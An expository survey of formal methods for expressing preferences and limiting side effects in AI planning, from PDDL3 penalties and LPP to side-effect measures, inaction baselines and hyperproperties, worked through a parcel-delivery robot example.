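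A cost function can't distinguish between plans that differ only in something it omits, and it may make the omitted damage more likely. Suppose breaking the vase costs 10, only steps have any other cost, and the robot finds a five-step route that misses the vase but knocks over a mirror. A planner without costs might have returned TIDY, but with these costs it always returns the route that breaks the mirror, because that is now the lowest-cost satisfying plan.

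## Adding preferences between formulas

A cost function must assign a number to everything it counts. A principal who can't choose a number for the vase may still know that they would rather find the vase whole than the door shut. They can write both wishes as soft requirements, which are formulas that should hold if possible, and rank the formulas. But a planner chooses between plans, which produce traces, so a tool first has to turn the ranking of formulas into a ranking of traces.

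### Penalties in PDDL3

Many planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extends the language with soft goals and with soft constraints on the states that a plan passes through. The constraints use a subset of LTL. The user names each soft requirement and writes a metric that adds up penalties for the violated ones. In an example on planning.wiki, the metric adds 10 if a lorry doesn't visit London before Glasgow, and 5 if it doesn't end at the depot. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total among those that meet the hard goals.

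Suppose the parcel robot's principal sets a penalty of 10 for breaking the vase and 5 for leaving the door open at the end. DIRECT and LATE then each get a penalty of 10, AROUND gets 5 and TIDY gets none. TIDY ranks first despite its length because this metric doesn't count steps.

These penalties are numerical costs attached to formulas, so a planner that handles only action costs and goals about the final state can work with them after a translation:

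1. For each soft constraint, the translation builds an automaton and stores its current state in extra variables, which every action updates.
2. The plan satisfies the constraint exactly if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The constraint has now become a soft goal about the final state.
3. For each soft goal, the translation adds two closing actions, and the plan must take one of them. The first is free but requires the goal to be true. The second costs as much as the penalty.
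4. A cost-optimal planner solves the resulting problem.

At the end of AROUND, the free action for closing the door is unavailable, so the plan must use the one that costs 5. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) proposes a translation that does without the automata in the first step.

### Qualitative rankings in LPP

*Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith) proposes a language in which the user ranks temporal formulas directly. A later journal version, *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (2011), calls the language LPP. In the running example, Claire is tired and wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order take-out or go to a restaurant, so many plans achieve her goal.

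The basic unit is a list of alternatives, each with a value between 0 (ideal) and 1 (worst). Claire's preferences about food might be

`eat pizza [0] ≫ eat spaghetti [0.4] ≫ eat crêpes [0.5]`

A plan receives the value of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none. If Claire eats pizza and crêpes, the value is 0, the same as for pizza alone. The values can also be words such as "good" and "bad", as long as they are ordered.

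A second list might express how much effort Claire is willing to make, with 0 for take-out, 0.2 for cooking with ingredients she already has, 0.7 for a restaurant and 0.9 for cooking after a trip to the shop. If she makes crêpes from ingredients in the kitchen, the plan scores 0.5 on food and 0.2 on effort. To combine the two lists, LPP provides the operators `&`, which takes the worse value, 0.5, and `|`, which takes the better one, 0.2. The user can also add the values or compare them lexicographically.

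An earlier language by Son and Pontelli used only the order of the alternatives. Bienvenu and colleagues added values because orders alone can be combined in few ways and leave many plans incomparable. In their language, LPP, any two plans are comparable, though they may tie.

For the parcel robot, the principal could write

`vase whole and door shut at the end [0] ≫ vase whole [0.3] ≫ door shut at the end [0.8]`

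TIDY then has the value 0, AROUND 0.3, and DIRECT and LATE 0.8.

PPLAN, the planner for this language, builds plans forwards, one action at a time. After each action, it rewrites every formula into a condition on the rest of the plan, which is called progression. For example, once the vase breaks, "the vase stays whole" becomes permanently false, while "the door is shut at the end" remains undecided. PPLAN estimates the best value each partial plan could still achieve and extends the one with the best estimate. Since no completion of a partial plan can be better than its estimate, the search finds an optimal plan among those up to a maximum length.

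On DIRECT's route, the estimate changes from 0 to 0.8 when the robot breaks the vase, so the search turns to the route through the door, where 0 is still achievable. If the maximum length is at least 9, PPLAN returns TIDY. If it is 8, TIDY is too long, so PPLAN returns AROUND.

### Preference automata

LPP can compare all plans because the user rates every alternative. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) argue in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* that people often can't rate them all. One plan may satisfy several temporal goals. For example, a robot whose owner prefers a clean living room to a clean bedroom may have enough battery to clean both. With n goals there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and few people have an opinion about every pair of combinations.

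A preference automaton leaves some pairs unranked. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu developed the construction, which works as follows for LTLf formulas:

1. An automaton for each formula tracks whether the trace so far satisfies it.
2. Running these automata side by side gives a single automaton with a set of states Q. The state it reaches at the end of a trace determines which of the formulas the trace satisfies.
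3. In place of accepting states, this automaton has a preorder E on Q, which is a relation that is reflexive and transitive. If (q, q′) is in E, then q is at least as good as q′.
4. To compare two traces w and w′, the tool looks up the states q and q′ that they reach.

| Is (q, q′) in E? | Is (q′, q) in E? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | w is better |
| no | yes | w′ is better |
| yes | yes | w and w′ are equally good |
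| no | no | w and w′ are incomparable |

In Kulkarni and colleagues' example, a drone has three packages to deliver. Its operator would rather deliver package 1 than only package 2 or only package 3, and would rather deliver both 2 and 3 than only one of them. The preferences don't rank package 1 alone against packages 2 and 3 together, so these outcomes are incomparable. The paper also describes package 2 alone as incomparable with packages 2 and 3 together, but this contradicts its list of preferences.

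### What "best" means under chance

If every plan has one certain outcome, a plan is best when no available plan is strictly better. Several plans may be best, and some of them may be incomparable with each other.

Preferences between formulas are harder to apply when chance is involved, because a single strategy can then produce different outcomes. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu studied this case for a single agent in a Markov decision process. No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, so the usual approach needs several. For example, a policy that keeps the vase whole in 90% of runs and the door shut in 40% is better than one that achieves 80% and 40%, but incomparable with one that achieves 50% and 90%. Finding the undominated policies is a multi-objective optimization problem.

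Kulkarni and colleagues extend the setting to stochastic games against an opponent with opposite preferences. Computing with several utilities is hard in such games, so they compare strategies by their worst outcomes. Strategy A dominates strategy B against a given opponent if none of B's least preferred outcomes is strictly better than any of A's, and at least one of A's is strictly better than one of B's. They look for a strategy that no other strategy dominates, whatever the opponent does.

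To find one, they give each outcome a rank. Outcomes that have nothing strictly above them receive rank 0. Once these are removed, the outcomes that now have nothing strictly above them receive rank 1, and so on. The algorithm finds the smallest k for which the agent can reach an outcome of rank k or better with probability 1. Its running time grows with the square of the size of the game and linearly with the number of ranks.

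In the case study, the delivery drone flies over a 5 × 5 grid while a second drone tries to stop it. A move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a neighbouring one. Either drone can attack the other if they share a cell, and the delivery drone has 10 rounds to complete its deliveries. The algorithm calculates which rank the delivery drone can guarantee from each starting cell. From three of the cells the paper discusses, it can guarantee only rank 3, which means no deliveries. From cells where the opponent can't block any of the pickups, it can guarantee rank 0, so the operator should start the drone in one of these cells.

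Ranks also order outcomes that the operator did not compare. In another example from the paper, v₁ is better than v₂, and both v₃ and v₅ are better than v₄. This gives v₁, v₃ and v₅ rank 0, and v₂ and v₄ rank 1. Although v₂ and v₃ are incomparable, the algorithm uses their ranks to break the tie and chooses a guarantee of v₃ over a guarantee of v₂.

The algorithm can also return a strategy that passes up a better outcome when one is available. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent ends up with v₂ or may choose between v₃ and v₄. The worst rank is 1 whichever the agent chooses, so the algorithm may return a strategy that picks v₄. By the definition above, the strategy that picks v₃ dominates it, although Kulkarni and colleagues claim that the algorithm never returns a dominated strategy.

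### Multi-tier goals

An agent can guarantee some goals and still take advantage of good luck to achieve others. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) arrange goals in a list φ₁, …, φₙ, where every trace that satisfies one formula must also satisfy all the earlier ones.

At any point in a run, a tier is enforceable if the agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does, and pending if the agent needs the environment's cooperation. An adaptive strategy always enforces the highest enforceable tier and keeps open the highest pending tier compatible with this guarantee. If the environment's response makes a higher tier enforceable, the strategy switches to enforcing that one.

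The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a circular building with four offices and two laboratories. The laboratories lie behind gates that the building manager can close. The first tier is to clean Office D, the second is to clean Laboratory II as well, and the third is to clean Laboratory II before Office D. Going to the laboratory first could satisfy the third tier, but the manager might lock the robot in, and then it would never clean Office D. The adaptive strategy therefore gives up the third tier to protect the first. It takes the route through the offices, cleans Office D, and goes on to the laboratory if the gate is still open.

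An adaptive strategy always exists. To compute one, the tool solves games for each tier and each pair of tiers, so the number of games grows with the square of the number of tiers. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that this takes little more work than ordinary LTLf synthesis, but they base that on complexity bounds and did not measure running times.

The parcel robot's principal could use the original task as the first tier, then add "the vase stays whole" in the second and "the door is shut at the end" in the third. DIRECT and LATE reach tier 1, AROUND reaches tier 2 and TIDY reaches tier 3. The door counts only if the vase survives, so a plan that broke the vase and left the door open would tie with DIRECT at tier 1.

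### Optimal LTLf synthesis

Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, drop the requirement that each goal include the previous one. The user gives a set of formulas, each with a value, and the tool satisfies as much of the set as it can. They distinguish three aims:

- Max-guarantee synthesis maximises the total value of the formulas that hold on every possible trace.
- Max-observation synthesis adds up the values of the formulas that hold on each trace, and maximises the total on the worst trace.
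- Incremental max-observation synthesis does the same after every possible history, so the agent raises its target when the environment gives it an opportunity.

In their example, a robot should visit as many of five rooms as possible. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. Max-guarantee synthesis chooses the first path because Room 1 is the only room that can be guaranteed in advance. Max-observation synthesis chooses the second, where the robot always visits at least two rooms. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and can now go either to Room 3 or to both Rooms 4 and 5. The ordinary max-observation strategy may choose Room 3, because the worst case over all runs is two rooms either way. The incremental strategy goes to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three.

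Cao and colleagues tested their tool on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the LTLf track of SYNTCOMP, splitting each into 2 to 50 formulas. On a laptop, with a limit of 300 seconds per specification, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060. Ordinary max-observation synthesis solved 1,005, and two algorithms for the incremental version solved 1,006 and 1,008. In 30 cases, time ran out while the tool was translating individual formulas into automata. The incremental feature added little running time and sometimes reduced it.

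Max-observation synthesis guaranteed a higher value than max-guarantee synthesis on only 16 specifications. It was noticeably slower on some, partly because there can be many ways to reach a given total. For example, a target of 16 formulas out of 20 has 4,845 possible combinations.

Treating the task as one goal among several can leave it undone. Suppose the parcel robot's set consists of `F delivered`, `G ¬in_lab`, `G ¬vase_broken` and `G ¬door_open`, all with the same value. Each of the four plans satisfies three of these formulas, but so does a robot that never moves, so the tool may return a controller that delivers nothing. The principal can give the delivery a higher value, or use a variant that Cao and colleagues describe, which maximises the observed value while guaranteeing chosen formulas.

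### Goals with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals alone are an insufficient basis for choosing actions, and that utilities are a better basis but lack many of the computational advantages of goals. They instead interpret a goal as a preference *ceteris paribus*, or "all else being equal". A principal with the goal `delivered` then prefers an outcome with a delivery to one without, if the two are otherwise the same.

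Suppose an outcome is the set of propositions true at the end. DIRECT ends with {`delivered`, `vase_broken`} and TIDY with {`delivered`}. Both deliver, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The goal doesn't even rank DIRECT above doing nothing. A robot that never moves ends with ∅, which differs from DIRECT's outcome in the vase as well as the delivery, so all else is not equal and neither outcome is preferred. TIDY does rank above doing nothing, because those two outcomes differ only in the delivery (if we ignore the robot's position and battery, as before). A planner that treats `F delivered` as a hard goal accepts DIRECT and TIDY alike.

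If the principal adds an intact vase as a second goal, TIDY becomes better than DIRECT, since their outcomes differ only in the vase. AROUND and DIRECT remain unranked, because their outcomes also differ in the door and the chair.

### DIRECT against AROUND

Now suppose the delivery and the ban on entering the laboratory are hard requirements, while "vase intact" and "door shut" are soft. "Door shut" could mean that the door never opens or only that it is shut at the end:

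| Plan | Vase intact | Door never opens | Door shut at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | no | yes | yes |
| AROUND | yes | no | no |
| TIDY | yes | no | yes |
| LATE | no | yes | yes |

We can call one plan better than another if it satisfies every soft requirement the other does and at least one more. On either reading of "door shut", DIRECT and AROUND are incomparable, because DIRECT satisfies only the requirement about the door and AROUND only the one about the vase.

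If the door must never open, TIDY ties with AROUND and LATE ties with DIRECT, with no ranking between the two pairs. If the door only has to be shut at the end, TIDY satisfies both requirements and is better than the other three plans. The principal then needs a priority only if TIDY is unavailable.

Incomparable plans differ from tied plans. Suppose the principal slightly prefers a quieter version of DIRECT to DIRECT. If DIRECT and AROUND were tied, the principal would also have to prefer the quieter version to AROUND. If they are incomparable, the principal need not prefer it, because a little less noise doesn't determine whether the vase matters more than the door.

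Ranking one formula above the other settles which plan is better. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sorts LTL formulas into levels of importance. It compares two plans by the sets of formulas they satisfy at the most important level, and moves to the next level only if those sets are the same. (Read literally, the paper's definition would stop at the first level even after a tie, but the paper describes the comparison as lexicographic.) With the vase formula on the first level and the door formula on the second, AROUND beats DIRECT, and swapping the levels reverses the result. With both formulas on the same level, the plans remain incomparable.

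The PDDL3 penalties of 10 and 5 also favour AROUND, but penalties add up. If AROUND left three doors open at 5 each, DIRECT would have the lower total penalty. Under a strict priority, AROUND would still rank above DIRECT, however many doors it left open.

Grandi and colleagues also let the designer choose where the agent's task ranks among these levels. If protecting the vase and keeping the door closed both rank above the delivery, the parcel robot does best by standing still. If the delivery comes first and the vase second, it takes AROUND or TIDY. Comparing two plans takes polynomial time, while deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like most forms of classical planning.

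### Preferences and unmentioned variables

Like formulas, preferences in most of these methods distinguish traces only by the variables they mention. If two traces agree on every variable in the soft requirements, they satisfy the same requirements, so they incur the same penalties in PDDL3 and have the same value in LPP. The same is true of preference automata. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu, 2025) defines them so that the order of two traces depends only on the states they reach.

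If the vase requirement ranks first and a requirement never to open a door ranks second, AROUND and TIDY tie, so the robot may leave the chair out of place. A route that avoids the vase and the door but knocks over a mirror would satisfy both soft requirements and beat all four plans.

Preferences can, however, cover things without naming each one. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, argue that expressing general patterns of preference requires a language that can refer to whole classes of outcomes. LPP has quantifiers, so Claire can state, without listing the dishes, that she never eats Chinese food. The robot's principal could likewise ask that no fragile object ever break, which covers the mirror, but the model still has to record which objects are fragile and whether they are broken.

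Under the ceteris paribus reading, goals rank two plans only if both plans end with the same values for every variable the goals don't mention. Suppose the principal's goals concern the delivery, the vase and the door, but not the chair. TIDY and AROUND end with different values for both the door and the chair, so these goals don't rank them. The other methods ignore the chair and put TIDY ahead. Leaving the plans unranked is more cautious, but an agent that has to act will still pick one unless it asks the principal.

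A principal can also write many more soft requirements than hard ones, because violating a soft one doesn't make the task impossible. They could add one for every variable in the model, requiring that it never change. With equal penalties for the vase, the door and the chair, DIRECT violates one requirement while AROUND and TIDY violate two each, so the planner chooses DIRECT and breaks the vase. If each variable only has to return to its original value by the end, TIDY violates none, so the planner chooses it. Without TIDY, the planner would choose DIRECT again, because it would violate one requirement and AROUND two.

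## Limiting side effects

Side effects are changes a plan makes to the world that are not part of its goal. A principal can limit them by writing a soft requirement for every variable in the model, but research on side effects starts from the idea that a tool could write those requirements itself. The tool penalises change in general, or the kinds of change that tend to get in other people's way, so nobody has to list what matters, such as the vase, beforehand.

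### Constraints for softbots

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software robot meets its goal of bringing disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

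Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of constraint. `dont-disturb(C)` requires that if C is true at the start, it stays true after every action. `restore(C)` requires that if C is true at the start, it is true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false. In temporal logic, `dont-disturb(C)` is `C → G C`. Without the goal exception, `restore(C)` is `C → F (¬X true ∧ C)` over finite traces.

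Neither constraint applies if C is already false at the start. An agent that must not make private files readable therefore doesn't have to hide a file that was already readable. For the same reason, `dont-disturb` constraints cannot contradict each other, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies any set of them.

`dont-disturb` takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over `restore`. The softbot therefore refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it can't finish its task otherwise.

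Whenever the planner considers a new action, it compares the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- It can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start.
- It can stop a conditional effect from occurring, by making the condition false first.
- It can make the effect harmless, for example by backing up a file before deleting it.
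- It can reject the action and look for another.

For `restore`, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds cleanup goals, dropping any that it can't achieve. It can miss a tidy plan if it chooses an action in the first phase whose mess can't be cleaned up. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, which they say is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

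The parcel robot's principal could write `dont-disturb(¬vase_broken)`, `restore(¬door_open)` and `restore(¬chair_moved)`. These rule out DIRECT and LATE, and they favour TIDY but still allow AROUND if TIDY is unavailable. The principal probably wants this, but had to name the vase to get it.

### Counting what a plan changes

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), look for measures that don't depend on such a list. Their simplest one counts changed variables, which planning researchers call fluents. Let I be the set of variables that are true at the start, and G the set that the goal requires to be true at the end. A plan has a fluent side effect for each variable that

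- is false at the start and true at the end, although it isn't in G, or
- is true at the start and false at the end.

A fluent-preserving plan has as few fluent side effects as possible. If we ignore the robot's position and battery, as before, counting these side effects ranks the four plans in the same order as equal penalties for lasting changes do. The planner returns TIDY, which has no side effects, although nobody mentioned the vase.

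Counting also works when some changes are unavoidable. When the principal forbade all other changes, a variable such as `parcel_in_hall` made the delivery impossible. With counting, that variable adds 1 to the total for every plan that leaves the parcel at the office, so the ranking stays the same.

If the parcel has to arrive within 8 steps, TIDY is too slow. The planner then returns DIRECT, which makes one change, rather than AROUND, which makes two.

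The result also depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the model has separate variables for shards on the floor and a wet carpet, DIRECT changes three variables and AROUND ranks higher. Klassen and colleagues note that a modeller could give some variables more weight than others, but somebody would again have to decide what the vase is worth.

### What other agents can still do

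Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is bad depends on the people and machines it affects. Keeping a screwdriver may suit a robot, but not someone else who needs it. They therefore measure what a plan prevents others from doing.

In their setting, one agent carries out its plan and then another agent may act. The plan has a goal side effect on agent i if i could have achieved some goal from the initial state but can't achieve it from the state that the plan leaves behind. The user supplies a finite set H of pairs, each consisting of a possible goal Ĝ and an agent i, and gives each pair a weight w(Ĝ, i). The plan's score is

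Σ w(Ĝ, i), summed over the pairs in H for which i can no longer achieve Ĝ.

A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will be i with goal Ĝ, such a plan minimises the probability that the next agent cannot achieve its goal.

A plan can also force other agents to find new ways to achieve their goals, even when every goal remains achievable. A policy side effect occurs if an agent's existing policy would have achieved its goal before the plan but no longer does. The score is defined in the same way, with policies in place of agents. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have worked, but not every policy side effect is a goal side effect.

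Klassen and colleagues illustrate both scores with their Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to reach a factory on a grid, and it leaks oil onto every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, all three goals become unreachable, so the goal score is 3 when all weights are 1.

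The truck can also clean up to three cells. In a second plan, it cleans some of them along the way, so the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. This lowers the goal score to 1. The policy score is 2 because the raccoon has to change its planned route and the beaver can't reach the wood.

For the parcel robot, let H contain three goals of a colleague: the vase intact, the door shut and the chair in place. The colleague can shut doors and move chairs but can't mend a vase. DIRECT scores 1 and AROUND scores 0, so with the 8-step limit the planner now returns AROUND. The ranking has reversed because the colleague can undo every change except the damage to the vase.

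Without the time limit, AROUND and TIDY both score 0, and the planner may leave the colleague to tidy up. Policy side effects can break this tie. Suppose the colleague's policy for all three goals is to do nothing. This works only if the vase, the door and the chair are already as the colleague wants them, so DIRECT scores 1, AROUND 2 and TIDY 0. These scores equal the counts of changed variables, and DIRECT again scores best under the 8-step limit. The user's choice of policies therefore matters as much as the choice of goals.

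Research on agents that learn from rewards has often considered only the agent's own abilities. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other rewards. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf without affecting its own future options, while shorter agents can no longer reach the object.

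### Turning side effects into costs

A standard cost-optimal planner can minimise all three kinds of side effect after a translation similar to the one for PDDL3 preferences. For fluent side effects, the translation adds a soft goal for each variable outside G to keep its original value, with a penalty of 1 if it changes. The plan incurs any penalties after an `end` action, which is available only once the plan has achieved the goal and which prevents further ordinary actions by the agent. Ordinary actions have zero cost, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects.

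For goal side effects, the planner must also work out what the other agents could do. Once the agent has achieved its goal, an action called `clone` saves a copy of all variables. For each pair in H, the plan resets the world to this copy and may then take any of the other agent's actions. If these actions achieve the other agent's goal, the plan can take a closing action with no penalty. Otherwise it must take one with a penalty equal to the pair's weight.

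For policy side effects, the user supplies a plan for each other agent. The translation works backwards through each plan and, for every k from 0 to the plan's length, calculates what must be true for the last k actions to reach the goal. The free action is available if at least one of these conditions holds, so the other agent can start partway through its plan if some of the work is already done. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that, in all three cases, the optimal plans for the translated problem correspond to the plans with the lowest scores.

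Because the planner resets the world before testing each goal, it considers the other agents' goals one at a time. Suppose two colleagues each need a whole roll of tape, and the robot uses all but one roll. Each colleague could still succeed alone, so the robot's score is 0, but only one of them can get the tape. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "somewhat myopic", since it doesn't consider sequences of future goals.

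### Results on twelve planning problems

Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on the wildlife domain and on adapted versions of three domains from planning competitions, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles and hoists store crates. All weights were 1. The table gives results for five of the twelve problems. Where a cell contains three numbers, they are changed variables, blocked policies and blocked goals:

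| Problem | Standard plan | Fluent-preserving plan | Policy-preserving plan: blocked policies | Goal-preserving plan: blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 / 3 / 3 | 13 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft (a) | 7 / 4 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Floor tiles (a) | 6 / 4 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor tiles (c) | 5 / 8 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage (c) | 14 / 3 / 2 | 10 / 3 / 0 | 3 | 0 |

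Changing fewer variables did not reliably reduce harm. In the wildlife domain, the fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer variables than the standard plan but still blocked everything the animals wanted to do. In the first floor-tile problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed two variables instead of six but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left achievable.

The other two methods did better by their own measures. Two of the twelve problems are copies of Storage (c) with irrelevant objects added. Among the other ten, the standard plan always blocked at least two policies. The policy-preserving plan blocked none in five problems and fewer than the standard plan in three more. The goal-preserving plan blocked a goal only in the wildlife domain. Klassen and colleagues caution that it is difficult to draw conclusions about quality because so much depends on the details of each domain.

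Avoiding side effects also took at least ten times as long as standard planning, which took about half a second per problem. In the largest copy of Storage (c), which had three times as many objects as the original, fluent-preserving planning time rose from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds and translation time from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds. The extra objects were irrelevant to the task, but the planner had to account for each of them.

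### When the goal is a temporal formula

Klassen and colleagues' translation handles goals that describe only the final state. To apply it to `F delivered ∧ G ¬in_lab` over finite traces, a tool can add the state of the formula's automaton to the world model and allow `end` only when that state is accepting. The rest of the translation stays the same, as long as the tool ignores the automaton's variables when counting side effects.

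A side-effect penalty has to exempt the changes that the formula requires. If it exempts every variable that the formula mentions, then under `¬in_lab U delivered` the robot can finish its run inside the laboratory without penalty, although the formula does not require it to go there. A better rule exempts only the changes that every satisfying plan must make.

A temporal goal can also give the robot a reason to undo the delivery. `F delivered` still holds if the robot carries the parcel back to the hall afterwards. This restores the original value of `parcel_in_hall`, so the plan has fewer side effects than one that leaves the parcel at the office. A final-state goal rules this out because `delivered` must be true at the end. With a temporal goal, the principal should write `F G delivered` before asking the tool to minimise change.

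Infinite traces have no final state to inspect, so the tool might add a penalty for every step at which a variable differs from its initial value. The total can then grow without limit unless the designers discount it, but discounting makes the penalty for damage smaller the later it happens. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per step, the broken vase adds a penalty of about 2.2 in DIRECT by the time of the delivery. In LATE the vase is broken for as many steps before the delivery, but the penalty is almost zero because those steps come 1,000 steps later.

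### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of change needs a baseline, which is the state or history that the tool compares the outcome with. Weld and Etzioni use the initial state, and so do Klassen and colleagues when they count changed variables. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from Dario Amodei and others that an agent with this baseline will resist every source of change, including natural processes and other agents, but they consider this less of a problem in classical planning, which assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything.

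In a real building, the tool could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. This is the inaction baseline. Suppose a colleague passes through the door at step 5 and always leaves it open. In TIDY, the robot shuts it again before step 9. The table counts the differences at step 9:

| Plan | Compared with the initial state | Compared with an idle robot |
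|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 2 (vase, door) | 1 (vase) |
| AROUND | 2 (door, chair) | 1 (chair) |
| TIDY | 0 | 1 (door) |

TIDY scores best when the baseline is the initial state, partly because the robot shuts a door that the colleague meant to leave open. Under the inaction baseline, shutting the door counts as interference, and the three plans tie. Weld and Etzioni expected similar trouble if an agent tried to clean up after everybody, since it doesn't know what others are trying to do and might start tidying while they are still working.

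*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares the effect of its action with the effect of doing nothing at that step only. The agent is therefore never penalised for doing nothing, or penalised repeatedly for the effects of a single action.

But putting something back is also a change compared with doing nothing. If nobody else is in the building and each change to a variable adds a penalty of 1, DIRECT scores 1, AROUND 2 and TIDY 4. TIDY is the most careful plan but gets the worst score, because it moves the door and the chair twice each. The method in the 2025 paper penalises only changes for the worse, which it estimates by averaging the losses over several imagined value functions. Shutting the door would then add no penalty unless one of these functions favoured an open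 door.

Stepwise comparison can also miss delayed damage. Suppose the robot lets go of a heavy trolley on a slope above the vase. At that step, the only difference is that the trolley is moving. A few steps later the trolley hits the vase, and it would have done so even if the robot had stood still at that later step, so the robot receives no penalty for the damage. To catch this, the tool has to predict the consequences of each action further ahead.

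### Why LTL cannot compare with doing nothing

A single trace is enough for a tool to check whether a variable has returned to its initial value, but not always enough to check whether the robot changed only what would have changed anyway.

In one trace, the robot delivers the parcel and the door opens at step 5, but the model doesn't record who opened it. If the trace comes from a building where a colleague opens the door at step 5 every day, it is acceptable. If it comes from a building where the door would have stayed shut without the robot, it is unacceptable. An LTL formula has the same truth value on this trace in both buildings, so no LTL formula can classify it correctly in both.

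*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. A trace property, such as one defined by an LTL formula, is a set P of traces. A system whose set of possible traces is T satisfies P if T ⊆ P, so each trace can be checked on its own. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. Whether one trace is acceptable may therefore depend on which other traces the system can produce.

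Their main example is noninterference, a security policy under which commands from users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. For every trace t in T, there must be a trace t′ in T that contains no secret commands but looks the same to the other users. Suppose we replace the secret commands with the robot's actions, and what the other users see with the state of the vase, the door and the chair. The policy then requires the robot to change only what would have changed anyway.

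HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. For the door, the principal could write

`∀π ∀π′. (G idle_π′ ∧ G (staff_π ↔ staff_π′)) → G (door_open_π ↔ door_open_π′)`

Here π and π′ are traces, and `door_open_π` refers to the door on trace π. The proposition `staff` represents what the colleagues do, and a complete formula would need a separate proposition for each thing they can do. If the robot stays idle on π′ and the colleagues behave the same on both traces, the door must behave the same on both. This requirement has an effect only if T includes traces on which the robot stays idle. A controller that always delivers has no such traces, so T has to include runs with the robot switched off.

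Ordinary LTL is enough in special cases. If the lights always go out at step 7, the principal can put that into the formula. More generally, the modeller can add a copy of each variable to track the value it would have if the robot were idle. Each trace of the larger model then contains both histories, so the LTL formula `G (door_open ↔ door_open_copy)` can require the door to be open exactly when it would have been with an idle robot. But the modeller has to know what people would have done without the robot, including, for example, a colleague who now holds the door open for it.

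Hyperproperties also affect tie-breaking. If a set of behaviours satisfies an LTL formula, a tool can pick any of them and the formula still holds. Clarkson and Schneider show that this isn't true of hyperproperties. Suppose a permissive strategy allows both AROUND and TIDY, whatever the parcel contains, so an observer can't infer the contents from an open door. If a tie-breaking rule then picks AROUND for confidential parcels and TIDY for all others, the robot still follows the strategy, but anyone who sees the open door can tell that a confidential parcel has arrived.

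### Consequences that the principal wants

People usually ask for something because of its consequences, and a general penalty on change can lower the robot's score because of them. Suppose the parcel contains batteries that the recipient puts in a lamp. The lamp was dark at the start and would have stayed dark if the robot had done nothing, so a lit lamp counts as a side effect under either baseline. The robot can therefore improve its score by delivering the parcel and then taking the batteries away. The stepwise baseline avoids this, because once the batteries have arrived, the recipient will light the lamp even if the robot does nothing more.

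Preserving other agents' abilities can also defeat the purpose of a task. If the task is to lock the laboratory, the principal wants visitors to lose the ability to enter it. But if H contains a visitor's goal of being in the laboratory, the robot gets a better score by locking the door and leaving the key in the lock. The principal can remove that goal from H, but only if they think to do so.

The choice of H can also cause harm. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt the environment further to preserve the goals in H, and so block goals that H leaves out.

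### Side effects on beliefs

A plan can also change what people know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) counts such changes as side effects if the objective didn't specify them. A robot can cause false beliefs by moving things while nobody is looking, and ignorance by putting them in unknown places. After DIRECT, for example, a colleague who was out of the room still believes the vase is whole.

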